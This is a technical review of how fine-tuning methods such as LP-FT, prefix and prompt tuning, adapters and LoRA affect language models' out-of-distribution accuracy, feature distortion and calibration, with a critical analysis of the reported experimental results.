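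This works because small changes to a network's weights change its outputs almost proportionally. In an infinitely wide network with random starting weights, the kernel stays constant throughout training, so one can work out the whole course of training in advance. A pretrained language model has neither infinite width nor random weights. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) investigated in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* whether the kernel describes its fine-tuning anyway. According to Tomihari and Sato, they found that it fits fine-tuning through a prompt, which keeps the original output layer. Fine-tuning RoBERTa with a new head is different because it replaces that layer.

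Tomihari and Sato write the model as f(x) = Vφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the feature vector, V the head and b a constant for each label. They then split the kernel for an input x and a training example xᵢ into two parts:

Θ(x, xᵢ) = P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)

P(x, xᵢ) = (φ₀(x)·φ₀(xᵢ) + 1) I

F(x, xᵢ) = V₀ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ

The subscript 0 marks values at the start of fine-tuning, and I is the identity matrix. P covers the effect of changing the head. It depends only on how similar the pretrained features of the two inputs are, so probing doesn't alter it. F covers the effect of changing the features, which reaches the output through the head. K, the kernel of the features, measures how far a step on xᵢ moves the features of x.

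Let δᵢ be the model's error on example i, meaning the true label minus the predicted probabilities, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. After one step on the whole training set,

change in features = η Σ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

change in logits = η Σ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ

where the logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The head appears once in the first formula and twice in F. Doubling the head therefore doubles the movement of the features, but it quadruples the change in the logits that this movement produces. To change the logits by a given amount, the model with the doubled head needs only half as much feature movement.

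A larger head doesn't by itself keep the features from changing, because it makes each step change them more. It helps only if training then needs fewer or smaller steps. Under LP-FT, the features also change less because the errors δᵢ are smaller after probing, when the predictions are already fairly good, and because the learning rate is usually lower. On the Amazon data, the learning rate that worked best on held-out reviews was ten times lower for LP-FT than for full fine-tuning.

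### Why probing leaves a large head

The standard training loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Once the model classifies most training examples correctly, increasing the size of the head's weights pushes those probabilities closer to 1 and lowers the loss further. Full fine-tuning can also change the features until the training errors nearly vanish, after which larger head weights lower the loss very little. Probing keeps the features fixed, so the head's weights keep growing.

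In RoBERTa, probing on the Amazon data increased the norm of the head (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) from 0.95 to about 120, whereas full fine-tuning left it at 0.95. RoBERTa's features probably contribute to this increase. Before fine-tuning, the feature vectors of different reviews have an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so they point in nearly the same direction, and a head needs large weights to magnify the small differences between them.

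Full fine-tuning hardly changed the head's size. In the theorem's two-layer network, the head and the features grow together, but in RoBERTa nearly all the adaptation seems to happen in the features. Tomihari and Sato plotted the head's weight vectors after full fine-tuning on CB and found them almost unchanged from their random initial values. The features had separated into clear groups by label, arranged to suit that arbitrary head.

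To test whether the size of the head matters, researchers rescaled it before fine-tuning, over a thousandfold range. On the film reviews, feature changes shrank almost steadily as head size increased, whether the head was random or came from linear probing. This experiment changes the head's size directly, so it is better evidence than a comparison of LP-FT with full fine-tuning, where the head's quality and the learning rate also differ.

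The kernel is less informative about accuracy than about movement. The formulas treat fine-tuning as a single step, while the real runs made ten passes through the data, a limitation that Tomihari and Sato acknowledge. They also tried predicting labels from the kernel alone. On RTE, an inference task with two labels, the kernel for ordinary fine-tuning got 53.0% of test examples right, and the kernel for LP-FT got 51.2% after fitting its training examples perfectly. Real fine-tuning reached 74.7% with the ordinary method and 76.8% with LP-FT. The kernel was at a disadvantage because it had only 250 of the 2,241 training examples, but these results still give little reason to believe that the approximation captures what RoBERTa learns on RTE.

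### Features that barely move

If feature movement is what damages OOD accuracy, methods that prevent it should be more robust. Tomihari and Sato measured the average distance between each input's features before and after training on the Amazon reviews:

| Method | Norm of head | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.95 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 18.4 |
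| LoRA | 1.81 | 11.6 | 7.53 | 6.74 | 8.72 |
| LP-FT | 120 | 2.27 | 2.54 | 2.06 | 1.86 |
| Probing, then LoRA | 118 | 2.24 | 2.56 | 2.08 | 1.85 |

LP-FT and probing followed by LoRA moved the features equally little, between a tenth and a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. Yet probing followed by LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning on every OOD set, by 1.0 point on DynaSent, 3.4 on tweets and 0.2 on film reviews. Only the gap on tweets is large enough to take seriously, but there is no sign of the improvement that such small movement should bring.

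On this benchmark, training the output layer first made LoRA less robust. Starting from a probed head raised LoRA's accuracy on Amazon reviews by 2.1 points but lowered it by 3.3 points on DynaSent and 6.5 on tweets. Both losses are more than three standard errors, so they are much less likely to be noise than the gains from LP-FT. Plain LoRA moved the features of Amazon reviews five times as far as LoRA with a probed head did, and it had the best scores of all five methods on DynaSent and tweets.

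The distortion theory strictly predicts only that OOD features move less than ID features. Under full fine-tuning, the OOD features moved about as far as the Amazon features (87% to 95% as far in one set of measurements, and 92% to 103% in another from the same paper). Under LoRA they moved only 58% to 75% as far, and LoRA had the higher OOD accuracy. Distance is a crude measure, because features can move a long way in a useless direction, but these figures don't fit the theory well.

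Another of their measurements, *Fisher's discriminant ratio*, gives a better idea of what went wrong. It compares the distance between classes with the spread within them, so a higher ratio means the labels are easier for a head to separate. Full fine-tuning raised it from 1.30 to 3.74 on Amazon reviews, but only from 1.24 to 1.49 on tweets and from 1.94 to 2.03 on DynaSent. The tweets' features moved nearly as far as the reviews' features, but positive and negative tweets did not become much better separated.

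Tomihari and Sato write that this ratio is higher on OOD data after LP-FT than after full fine-tuning, and take it as a sign that LP-FT learns more robust features. In their results, though, the ratio is higher after LP-FT only on DynaSent (2.20 against 2.03). It is slightly lower on tweets (1.45 against 1.49) and also lower on film reviews (20.2 against 22.6).

### The cost in calibration

A large head tends to make a model overconfident. A model is well *calibrated* if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are correct. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and the *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any confidence band (here there are 15).

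LP-FT had a higher expected error than full fine-tuning on six of the eight GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. The difference was usually small. It was largest on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the expected error was 18.9% with LP-FT and 13.6% with full fine-tuning. The maximum errors on that task were 40.8% and 23.3%, respectively.

*Temperature scaling* corrects the overconfidence with little computation. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to make the probabilities fit held-out data as well as possible. If a model with two labels gives them logits of 4 and 0, its confidence in the first is 98%. With a temperature of 2, the logits become 2 and 0 and the confidence drops to 88%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. Dividing the logits by 2 is equivalent to halving the head and the constants b after training, so it doesn't undo the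 effect that the large head had on the features.

On BoolQ, temperature scaling cut the expected error of LP-FT to 2.4% and that of full fine-tuning to 1.8%. On RTE, it reduced the maximum error of LP-FT from 64.0% to 13.9%. It was less successful on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, where LP-FT still had an expected error of 9.5%, compared with 4.5% for full fine-tuning.

These are all ID results. Tomihari and Sato did not report calibration on the OOD sets, and a temperature that suits Amazon reviews may not suit tweets, so how well LP-FT is calibrated on unfamiliar text remains unknown. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) measured OOD calibration in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, but on images and without temperature scaling. LP-FT had a larger calibration error than full fine-tuning on two of three datasets (11% against 8%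 on CIFAR-10, and 13% against 7% on Living-17) and a much smaller one on DomainNet (11% against 36%), where full fine-tuning also had very low accuracy.

### Shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that feature distortion only partly explains lost robustness. Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that fits the training data, even if a more complicated one would predict better on other data. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*.

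They demonstrated it with pictures made of two parts, a photograph and a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label, but in training the digit matched it 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. They adapted a pretrained image network to these pictures, then tested it on photographs from another source with the digits paired at random. A model that had learned to read the digit would do badly:

| Digit matches label in training | Probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
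|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

The fully fine-tuned model got about 98% or more of the new photographs right when the digits still matched the labels, so the new source of photographs can't explain its failure in the table. The model had come to depend on the digits, although its pretrained features were good enough for a probe to get nearly 80% right with the digits scrambled.

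Trivedi and colleagues changed the probing stage of LP-FT to test whether reduced distortion explains its benefit. In one version, they trained the head to give stable answers under small, deliberately chosen changes to the features, which should discourage it from relying on a brittle cue. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 task, this raised LP-FT's average OOD accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0%. Less distortion can't account for the gain, because the adapted features were about as similar to the pretrained ones as before (0.784 against 0.785, where 1 means no change). But on DomainNet and Living-17, the new version changed OOD accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, so the direct evidence comes from only one of the three datasets.

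Simplicity bias could explain how probing followed by LoRA can leave RoBERTa's features almost intact and still do badly on tweets. Suppose the pretrained features already detect phrases like "sent it back", which indicate a bad product review but rarely occur in tweets. A probe trained on reviews would put large weights on those features, and all later training would start from that head. Trivedi and colleagues warn that if the probe already reaches a low loss with simple features, there may be little loss left to drive the learning of more complex ones in the second stage. Tomihari and Sato did not look for such cues in their probed heads, so this explanation is a guess. It also doesn't explain why LP-FT, which started from the same kind of head, did less badly.

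### Larger models

RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards, and few studies have tested LP-FT on larger language models. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure LP-FT's OOD accuracy on a model with billions of weights. Tomihari's reinforcement-learning experiment with Pythia-2.8B did not measure it either. This may be partly because most large models have no new head to train.

Reward models get a new output layer. Yang, Ding and colleagues cite the distortion theory as motivation for their remedy, which trains the original output layer as well. With 40,000 training examples on Gemma-2B, the best version raised ID accuracy by 2.7 points, HHH-Alignment by 8.4 and MT-Bench by 3.9. These gains are several times larger than any that LP-FT achieved on BOSS.

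Yang, Ding and colleagues don't show that protecting the pretrained features explains the improvement, though. With 400,000 examples, they tried an ensemble of three ordinary reward models, which does nothing to preserve those features. The ensemble gained 3.4 points on HHH-Alignment, about half of the 6.4 points their own method gained, and scored slightly higher than their method on MT-Bench (73.7 against 73.4). They did not test LP-FT, although they had already trained a head on frozen features for comparison and could have started full training from there.

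## Do prefix tuning and prompt tuning carry over better to new topics and domains?

In the two papers that introduced them, prefix tuning and prompt tuning did better than full fine-tuning on most of the new topics and domains tested. But much of the average gain comes from one or two test sets, and later results are mixed. Both methods freeze the whole pretrained model, including its output layer, and train only vectors placed before the input.

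### How the two methods work

The language models discussed here are transformers, which use *attention* layers. For each token, an attention layer computes a query and compares it with a key from every token available to it. It then averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) added extra keys and values to every layer, as if a few more tokens preceded the text. Gradient descent adjusts these "virtual tokens" but not the model's own weights.

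In GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model with 345 million weights, each virtual token needs a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in all 24 layers, or 49,152 numbers. For one task, Li and Liang trained five virtual tokens, or about 250,000 numbers, which is less than 0.1% of the model's size. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so they used an auxiliary network to generate it from a smaller matrix and discarded the network afterwards.

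Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, show what the prefix does inside one attention layer. The new output is a mixture:

new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × weighted average of the prefix's values

Here α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. If every token matched the query equally well, ten virtual tokens would get a quarter of the attention with a 30-token input but only 1% with a 990-token input. A prefix therefore has less influence on long texts. This fits Li and Liang's finding that the best prefix length was about 10 for short data tables and 200 for news articles.

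Prompt tuning is simpler than prefix tuning. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put trainable vectors in front of the input at the first layer only, and the frozen model computes the activations in the later layers. Unlike the vectors of a written prompt, which must each correspond to a real word, these can take any value. A prompt of 100 vectors for the largest T5 model has 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 trainable numbers, about 0.004% of the model's 11 billion weights.

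Training vectors only at the input layer gives less control than training a full prefix, which has vectors at every layer. In Li and Liang's tests on GPT-2, ten input-layer vectors scored 62.2 on writing restaurant descriptions from data, compared with 69.7 for a full prefix. Lester and colleagues got competitive results with input-layer vectors on larger models.

### Why freezing was expected to help

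Li and Liang reasoned that because pretraining uses general-purpose text, preserving the pretrained weights might help with domains missing from the task data. They left the cause of their results as an open question. Lester and colleagues added that a few vectors can't store much about a training set, so the model has less opportunity to memorise particular words or accidental patterns. However, the shortcuts that Trivedi and colleagues studied in image models are simple by definition, so a small prompt may be enough to learn one.

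A prefix also changes the model's features, even though the weights are frozen. Removing the prefix restores the original model exactly, so there is no lasting forgetting. But while a prefix trained on Amazon reviews is in place, the tokens of a tweet attend to it too, which changes the tweet's features in ways that may not be useful.

### New topics in tables and news

Li and Liang's first test used WebNLG, a set of 22,000 examples in which a model turns facts about something, such as a monument, into a sentence. The training data covers nine categories, and half the test set comes from five others. BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with human-written reference texts.

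The second test used XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and BART-large, a text-to-text model from Facebook. One version of the test trained the model on news and tested it on sport. The other trained it on world, UK and business news and tested it on other news sections such as health and technology. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference, allowing gaps.

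| Test | Model | Full fine-tuning | Prefix tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, seen categories (BLEU) | GPT-2 Medium | 64.2 | 62.9 | −1.3 |
| WebNLG, unseen categories | GPT-2 Medium | 27.7 | 45.6 | +17.9 |
| WebNLG, seen categories | GPT-2 Large | 65.3 | 63.4 | −1.9 |
| WebNLG, unseen categories | GPT-2 Large | 43.1 | 47.7 | +4.6 |
| XSUM, all topics (ROUGE-L) | BART-large | 37.25 | 36.05 | −1.20 |
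| XSUM, news to sport | BART-large | 30.26 | 31.51 | +1.25 |
| XSUM, some news to other news | BART-large | 31.15 | 31.47 | +0.32 |

In every case, prefix tuning scored slightly lower on familiar topics and higher on new ones, as one would expect if full fine-tuning gives up some generality for a better fit. The XSUM score on all topics came from a fairly large prefix, 2% of the model's size. A 0.1% prefix scored 35.05.

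The size of the benefit is much less certain. The 17.9-point gain on GPT-2 Medium shrinks to 4.6 on GPT-2 Large because full fine-tuning improved by 15.4 points and prefix tuning by only 2.1. Li and Liang give no spread for these scores, so full fine-tuning's 27.7 on GPT-2 Medium could partly reflect an unlucky run or poor training settings. They also list the best published system at the time, a fully fine-tuned T5-large, which scored 52.8 on the unseen categories, higher than either GPT-2 model with a prefix. This shows that full fine-tuning can carry over well to these categories, though not which method is better for a given model.

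They also trained only the top two layers of GPT-2 Medium. This left most of the pretrained weights unchanged, yet the model scored 18.9 on the unseen categories, even lower than full fine-tuning. Adapters, which leave all the original weights frozen, did about as well as prefixes. So preserving most of the weights is not enough, and where the trainable weights are seems to matter as well.

The XSUM comparison has a different weakness. The fine-tuning score on all topics comes from the original BART paper, while the models in the topic tests were trained on different, smaller datasets. Li and Liang don't report how the news-trained models scored on the kind of news they were trained on. The reversal may therefore be partly due to the amount of data, since they also found that prefix tuning compares better with full fine-tuning when examples are scarce.

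### From SQuAD to other question-answering sets

Lester and colleagues trained T5 on SQuAD, the Wikipedia question-answering set, and tested it on six MRQA sets without further training. They ran each method three times. The scores are F1, with standard deviations:

| Test set | Material | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
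| TextbookQA | school textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedical text | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | films | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

Prompt tuning scored higher on four of the six OOD sets, and its average lead over all six was 2.0 points. Without TextbookQA, the average difference is −0.1. The gain on TextbookQA is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise between runs. The much smaller gain on BioASQ is also unlikely to be noise. The two losses are both under two standard errors. The standard errors are rough because there were only three runs, but the variation between runs makes the losses less certain than the gains.

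Lester and colleagues suggest that prompt tuning helps most when the domain shift is large, and point out that DROP comes from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does. Other sets fit this explanation less well. RE is also from Wikipedia, but prompt tuning did slightly better on it, while full fine-tuning did better on DuoRC, which is about films. Although DROP shares a source with SQuAD, its questions differ in that they require reasoning such as counting or arithmetic.

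The two methods nearly tie on SQuAD, so a difference in ID accuracy can't explain the OOD gaps. This makes the comparison more informative than the ones on WebNLG and XSUM. But it covers only one pair of methods on one model, and two points are too few to show what OOD score is normal for a given ID score. The fine-tuned model may have done unusually badly on TextbookQA for reasons largely unrelated to changing every weight. Awadalla and colleagues compared many question-answering models at equal ID accuracy and found no significant advantage for parameter-efficient methods.

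Lester and colleagues don't give the size of the T5 model used in the transfer tests, although their other results show that how well prompt tuning works depends heavily on model size. In their main experiments, full fine-tuning started from the standard T5 1.1, while prompt tuning started from a version trained for 100,000 more steps on ordinary text. They added those steps because T5's original training, filling gaps between special markers, produces a model that is hard to control with a prompt. If the transfer tests used the same two starting points, the extra pretraining could explain part of the difference.

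### Between two paraphrase tasks

Lester and colleagues also tested transfer between QQP, which asks whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates, and MRPC, which asks whether two sentences from the news are paraphrases. They again ran each method three times:

| Training set → test set | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP → MRPC | full fine-tuning | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 2.1 |
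| QQP → MRPC | prompt tuning | 76.3 ± 0.1 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |
| MRPC → QQP | full fine-tuning | 74.9 ± 1.3 | 70.9 ± 1.2 |
| MRPC → QQP | prompt tuning | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 69.7 ± 0.3 |

F1 here combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct with the share of true paraphrases found. Prompt tuning was clearly better than full fine-tuning when trained on QQP and tested on MRPC, and the two methods were about equal in the other direction. Neither carried over especially well to MRPC. Paraphrases make up 68.4% of the pairs in MRPC's validation set, so a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would get 68.4% accuracy and an F1 of 81.2, the same F1 as full fine-tuning.

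A second study got much lower scores from prompt tuning on the same transfers. Guo, Li and Yu (2022), in *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation*, trained prompts for T5-large with three random seeds. Accuracy was 65.7 ± 3.4 from QQP to MRPC and 60.9 ± 4.6 from MRPC to QQP. Always predicting the more common label would score higher on both. The two studies' results differ by 10.6 points on MRPC and 14.5 on QQP, several times the difference Lester and colleagues found between methods.

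A prompt trained on one dataset can do worse on another than no trained prompt. T5-large scored 55.4% on the inference task CB with only a written instruction, but averaged 47.6% after prompt tuning on SNLI, another inference dataset. CB's test set is so small that this is a difference of about four answers. Other transfers worked well. For example, a prompt trained on MNLI scored 79.2% on SNLI, compared with 35.9% without prompt tuning.

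Guo and colleagues also found signs that a small prompt can overfit. Adding small worst-case changes to the training inputs, a standard way to discourage overfitting, raised accuracy from 65.7% to 69.4% on MRPC and from 79.2% to 81.8% on SNLI. Their prompts had only about 102,000 trainable parameters, so Lester and colleagues' capacity argument can't be a complete explanation. But Guo and colleagues did not test a fully fine-tuned model on these transfers, and it might have overfitted more.

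### Dialogue systems

A dialogue system for travel bookings has to fill in slots that describe what the user wants, such as the destination of a train or the price range of a hotel. *Prompter* (Aksu, Kan and Chen, 2023) generates a prefix from the written description of each slot, so a new domain gets its own prefixes without any training examples. The experiments used five of the seven domains in MultiWOZ, a set of travel-booking conversations, because the other two have too few test examples. Aksu, Kan and Chen trained models on four of the five domains and tested them on the remaining one.

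They expected freezing to help, but it did not improve performance in new domains. They give no score for a fully frozen model, so the size of any loss is unknown. Training every weight throughout wasn't ideal either. They settled on training every weight for 1,000 steps, then freezing all but the first and last layers of T5's encoder (which reads the input) and decoder (which writes the output).

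This result is evidence against freezing the model from the start, but not against limiting how much of it changes. When Aksu and colleagues applied the schedule to an earlier T5 system without prefixes, accuracy rose in all five domains, by an average of 2.1 points over the published scores. However, they chose the schedule by comparing results on the train-booking domain, which was one of the test domains. The alternatives scored between 30.2% and 39.7% on that domain, with no clear relation to the number of frozen layers, so the chosen schedule may have scored best partly by chance.

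With the same schedule and starting model, the prefixes themselves raised average accuracy only from 36.4% to 37.2%. Most of the gain came from train bookings (35.3% to 39.0%), and accuracy on hotels fell slightly. Prompts at the input layer did worse, helping only with train bookings and lowering accuracy on hotels from 18.5% to 15.4%. Aksu and colleagues think the effect of such prompts fades before it reaches the output, since the dialogues are 100 to 400 tokens long.

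These experiments used small T5 models, which may not have learned enough about the task in pretraining for freezing to help. RoBERTa's poor results with linear probing suggested that its features had the same limitation. Results on clinical text give this explanation some support. In *Model Tuning or Prompt Tuning?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models to find social information, such as a patient's living situation, in notes from one hospital database, and tested them on notes from the University of Washington. A frozen model with 8.9 billion weights and trained prompts at every layer did best on the new notes. But frozen models with 345 million weights did much worse than tuned ones on the standard tests.

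### Search engines

The broadest result in favour of prefixes comes from text retrieval, where a model finds passages relevant to a query. *Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning Makes Generalized and Calibrated Neural Text Retrievers* (2022) uses P-Tuning v2, which trains vectors at every layer of a frozen model, much like prefix tuning (*A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, 2025). The paper tests the method on 15 datasets from BEIR, a benchmark for retrieval in unfamiliar domains.

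*Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning Makes Generalized and Calibrated Neural Text Retrievers* (2022) reports that prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning by an average of 5.2 points with DPR, a retriever that represents each passage as a single vector. With ColBERT, which compares queries and passages word by word, prefix tuning led by an average of 2.4 points and was ahead on 13 of the 15 datasets. The two tuning methods performed similarly in-domain. A lead on 13 datasets is harder to attribute to one unusual test set than the average gain in question answering. However, retrieval differs from question answering because the model has to place related texts close together instead of producing an answer.

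### Noisy training text

In *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data*, Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu (2022) conclude that full fine-tuning is more robust than prefix tuning. They used sentences from financial news labelled positive, negative or neutral. They corrupted the training and validation data with typing errors, random characters, missing words or scanning errors, but kept the test set clean. The experiment therefore measures how well each method learns from corrupted data, not how well a model trained on clean text performs on corrupted text.

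When half the words in each sentence were corrupted, fully fine-tuned BERT scored 0.5 to 1.7 F1 points higher than prefix-tuned BERT over five runs. The prefix-tuned results also varied more for typing and scanning errors, and in both cases the difference in F1 was less than two standard errors.

Prefix tuning overtook full fine-tuning when Balakrishnan and colleagues replaced words in the training sentences with their opposites but kept the original labels, so that "sales increased" might be labeled negative. Prefix tuning then scored 64.1 on clean sentences, and full fine-tuning scored 62.2. They attribute this to full fine-tuning adapting more closely to the corrupted data. That would fit the capacity argument, since a method that learns the training set less thoroughly also learns fewer of its errors.

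### Newer models

Prefix tuning has done worse than full fine-tuning on more recent chat models, even with familiar data. Wang and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one training example per class and five trials. On DBpedia, a topic-classification task, LLaMA2 scored 61.3% with prefix tuning and 92.6% with full fine-tuning. On GoEmotions, which has many emotion labels, the scores were 5.6% and 32.7%. With Qwen2.5, prefix tuning scored 12 to 17 points lower than full fine-tuning on all three tasks.

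Wang and colleagues attribute this to the prefix and the input competing for attention. They move the prefix's contribution outside the attention average, so that long inputs don't dilute it, and report much better scores. Their results for ordinary prefix tuning are the baseline for this new method, and come from one prefix length and tiny training sets. Li and Liang had found the reverse on older models, where prefix tuning was ahead by an average of 2.9 BLEU points when trained on 50 to 500 examples.

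The generalisation test doesn't settle whether prefixes help newer models with new domains. Models trained on tasks such as emotion or topic classification were evaluated on Banking77, where the task is to identify what a bank's customer wants. Both the task and the labels change, so a drop in accuracy on Banking77 is closer to forgetting than to a loss of out-of-distribution accuracy on the same task.

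## Do adapters and LoRA preserve what the model knew?

Adapters and LoRA leave the pretrained weights intact, but the model can still lose accuracy on other tasks and on unfamiliar text. Like a prefix, the added weights change the features of every input while they are in place. Adapters have transferred better than full fine-tuning from English to other languages. At its standard settings, LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, often because the model has also learned less. Its results on out-of-distribution data are mixed.

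### How they change a frozen model

An adapter is a small network with a narrow middle. It takes a feature vector h of length d, compresses it to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to length d and adds the original vector:

h′ = f₂(tanh(f₁(h))) + h

Here f₁ is the *down-projection*, f₂ the *up-projection*, and the final "+ h" the *skip connection*. Because of the skip connection, an adapter with weights near zero passes its input on almost unchanged, so training can start from nearly the original model.

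In *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, He, Liu and colleagues (2021) put two adapters in each transformer layer, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward step. They also trained the output layer and the layers that rescale the features. BERT-base has 12 layers and feature vectors of length 768. With an inner width of m = 64, each adapter has 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights (plus a few constants), and all 24 together have about 2.4 million, or 2% of the model's size.

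LoRA changes a weight matrix W directly:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The *rank* r is much smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that sets the size of the update. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero when training begins. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while A and B at rank 16 have 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many. After training, one can add the update to W, so the model runs no slower than before.

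The rank r limits what a LoRA update can respond to. The matrix A reduces each input to r numbers, and the matrix B turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank 1, the update can respond to only one pattern in the input and can change the output along only one direction.

### Adapters on familiar data

He et al. used Merchant et al.'s method to compare BERT's features before and after training, correlating the similarities between pairs of tokens. At every layer, the features stayed closer to the originals with adapters than with full fine-tuning. The top layers changed most in both cases.

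They interpret this as less forgetting, but they measured how similar the model's features stayed, not what it could still do. The sentences they used also came from the fine-tuning task. The result therefore shows that these adapters change the model's features less on in-distribution text, but not how adapters affect the model on unfamiliar text.

Adapters' accuracy may not come from staying close to the pretrained model, either. He et al. also tried *mixout*, which keeps a fully fine-tuned model near its starting point by randomly swapping pretrained weights back in during training. Mixout raised accuracy on two of four tasks and lowered it on the other two, and adapters did better than mixout on all four.

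Adapters helped most when training examples were scarce. On four tasks with 515 to 4,169 examples, such as classifying citations in research papers, RoBERTa-base scored an average of 1.9 points higher with adapters than with full fine-tuning. On four tasks with 20,000 to 180,000 examples, the two methods scored about the same. These are all ID tests because the training and test examples come from the same source, even though the research papers may be unlike RoBERTa's pretraining text.

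He et al. attribute the small-data gains to less overfitting, since adapters have far fewer trainable weights. Their comparison of adapter sizes fits this explanation poorly. On the four small tasks, the narrowest adapters (m = 64) scored 77.2, below full fine-tuning's 78.5, while the widest (m = 256) scored 80.4. If the number of weights were the whole explanation, the narrowest adapters should have had the largest advantage.

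One of their English tests, the "mismatched" test set of the inference dataset MNLI, does use text from genres that are missing from the training data. After training on 1,000 examples, BERT with adapters scored 3.8 points higher than fully fine-tuned BERT on the mismatched set and 4.2 points higher on the ordinary one. For RoBERTa, the gains were 0.1 and 0.6 points. So adapters made the models better at inference in general, with no extra benefit on new genres. The shift is also very mild, since all these models scored about as well or better on the mismatched set.

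### From English to other languages

The main OOD evidence for adapters is cross-lingual. He and colleagues trained XLM-R-large, a text encoder pretrained on 100 languages, on English examples only, then tested it in other languages. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, recognising names of people and places, and XNLI, a translated version of MNLI. The scores are averages over all languages except English, and the last column shows the gain on languages outside the Indo-European family:

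| Task | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Difference | Difference, non-Indo-European |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | 73.61 | 75.20 | +1.59 | +3.15 |
| Name recognition (F1) | 63.32 | 65.95 | +2.63 | +2.16 |
| XNLI (accuracy) | 78.64 | 79.43 | +0.79 | +0.57 |

Adapters did better on all three tasks, even though each has at least 20,000 training examples and adapters had shown little benefit on large English datasets. He et al. suggest that preserving pretrained knowledge matters more here because the model's only knowledge of the other languages comes from pretraining.

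Better performance in English doesn't explain the gains on tagging and name recognition. The English scores, estimated from the averages with and without English, were slightly lower with adapters (about 96.3 against 96.7 on tagging, and 84.0 against 84.5 on name recognition). On XNLI, however, the English score rose by about a point, at least as much as the average for the other languages, so the gain there could mean only that adapters produced a better classifier.

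The size of the gain on name recognition is uncertain. An earlier published run of full fine-tuning scored 64.87 in the other languages, 1.55 points higher than He and colleagues' attempt to reproduce it. Compared with that earlier run, the adapters' advantage shrinks from 2.63 points to 1.08 on name recognition but grows slightly on part-of-speech tagging, from 1.59 to 2.06. He and colleagues also searched a somewhat wider range of settings for adapters, tuning their width as well as the learning rate.

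### Is LoRA a gentler version of full fine-tuning?

In a linear model, where the features of an input x are Wx, LoRA and full fine-tuning have nearly the same effect at the start of training. Tomihari and Sato proved this with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. They treated training as a single pass during which the kernel stays constant.

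In this model, the part of the kernel that comes from changing the head is identical for the two methods. The part that comes from changing the features is, for full fine-tuning,

F(x, xᵢ) = (x · xᵢ) V₀V₀ᵀ

where xᵢ is a training input and V₀ is the starting head. A step on xᵢ moves the features of x in proportion to the overlap x · xᵢ. If the two inputs have nothing in common, the features of x stay where they are, as in the feature distortion theory.

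LoRA starts B at zero, so at first changing A has no effect and training updates only B. A compresses each input before B receives it, which replaces the overlap x · xᵢ with (Ax) · (Axᵢ). A is random, and random compression roughly preserves overlaps up to a scale factor. If the entries of A have variance σ², the new overlap averages σ²r(x · xᵢ). LoRA's kernel for the features is therefore roughly σ²r times that of full fine-tuning.

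The proof also bounds the difference. For inputs no longer than c and any ε between 0 and 1,

‖F_LoRA − σ²r F‖ ≤ cε‖V₀V₀ᵀ‖

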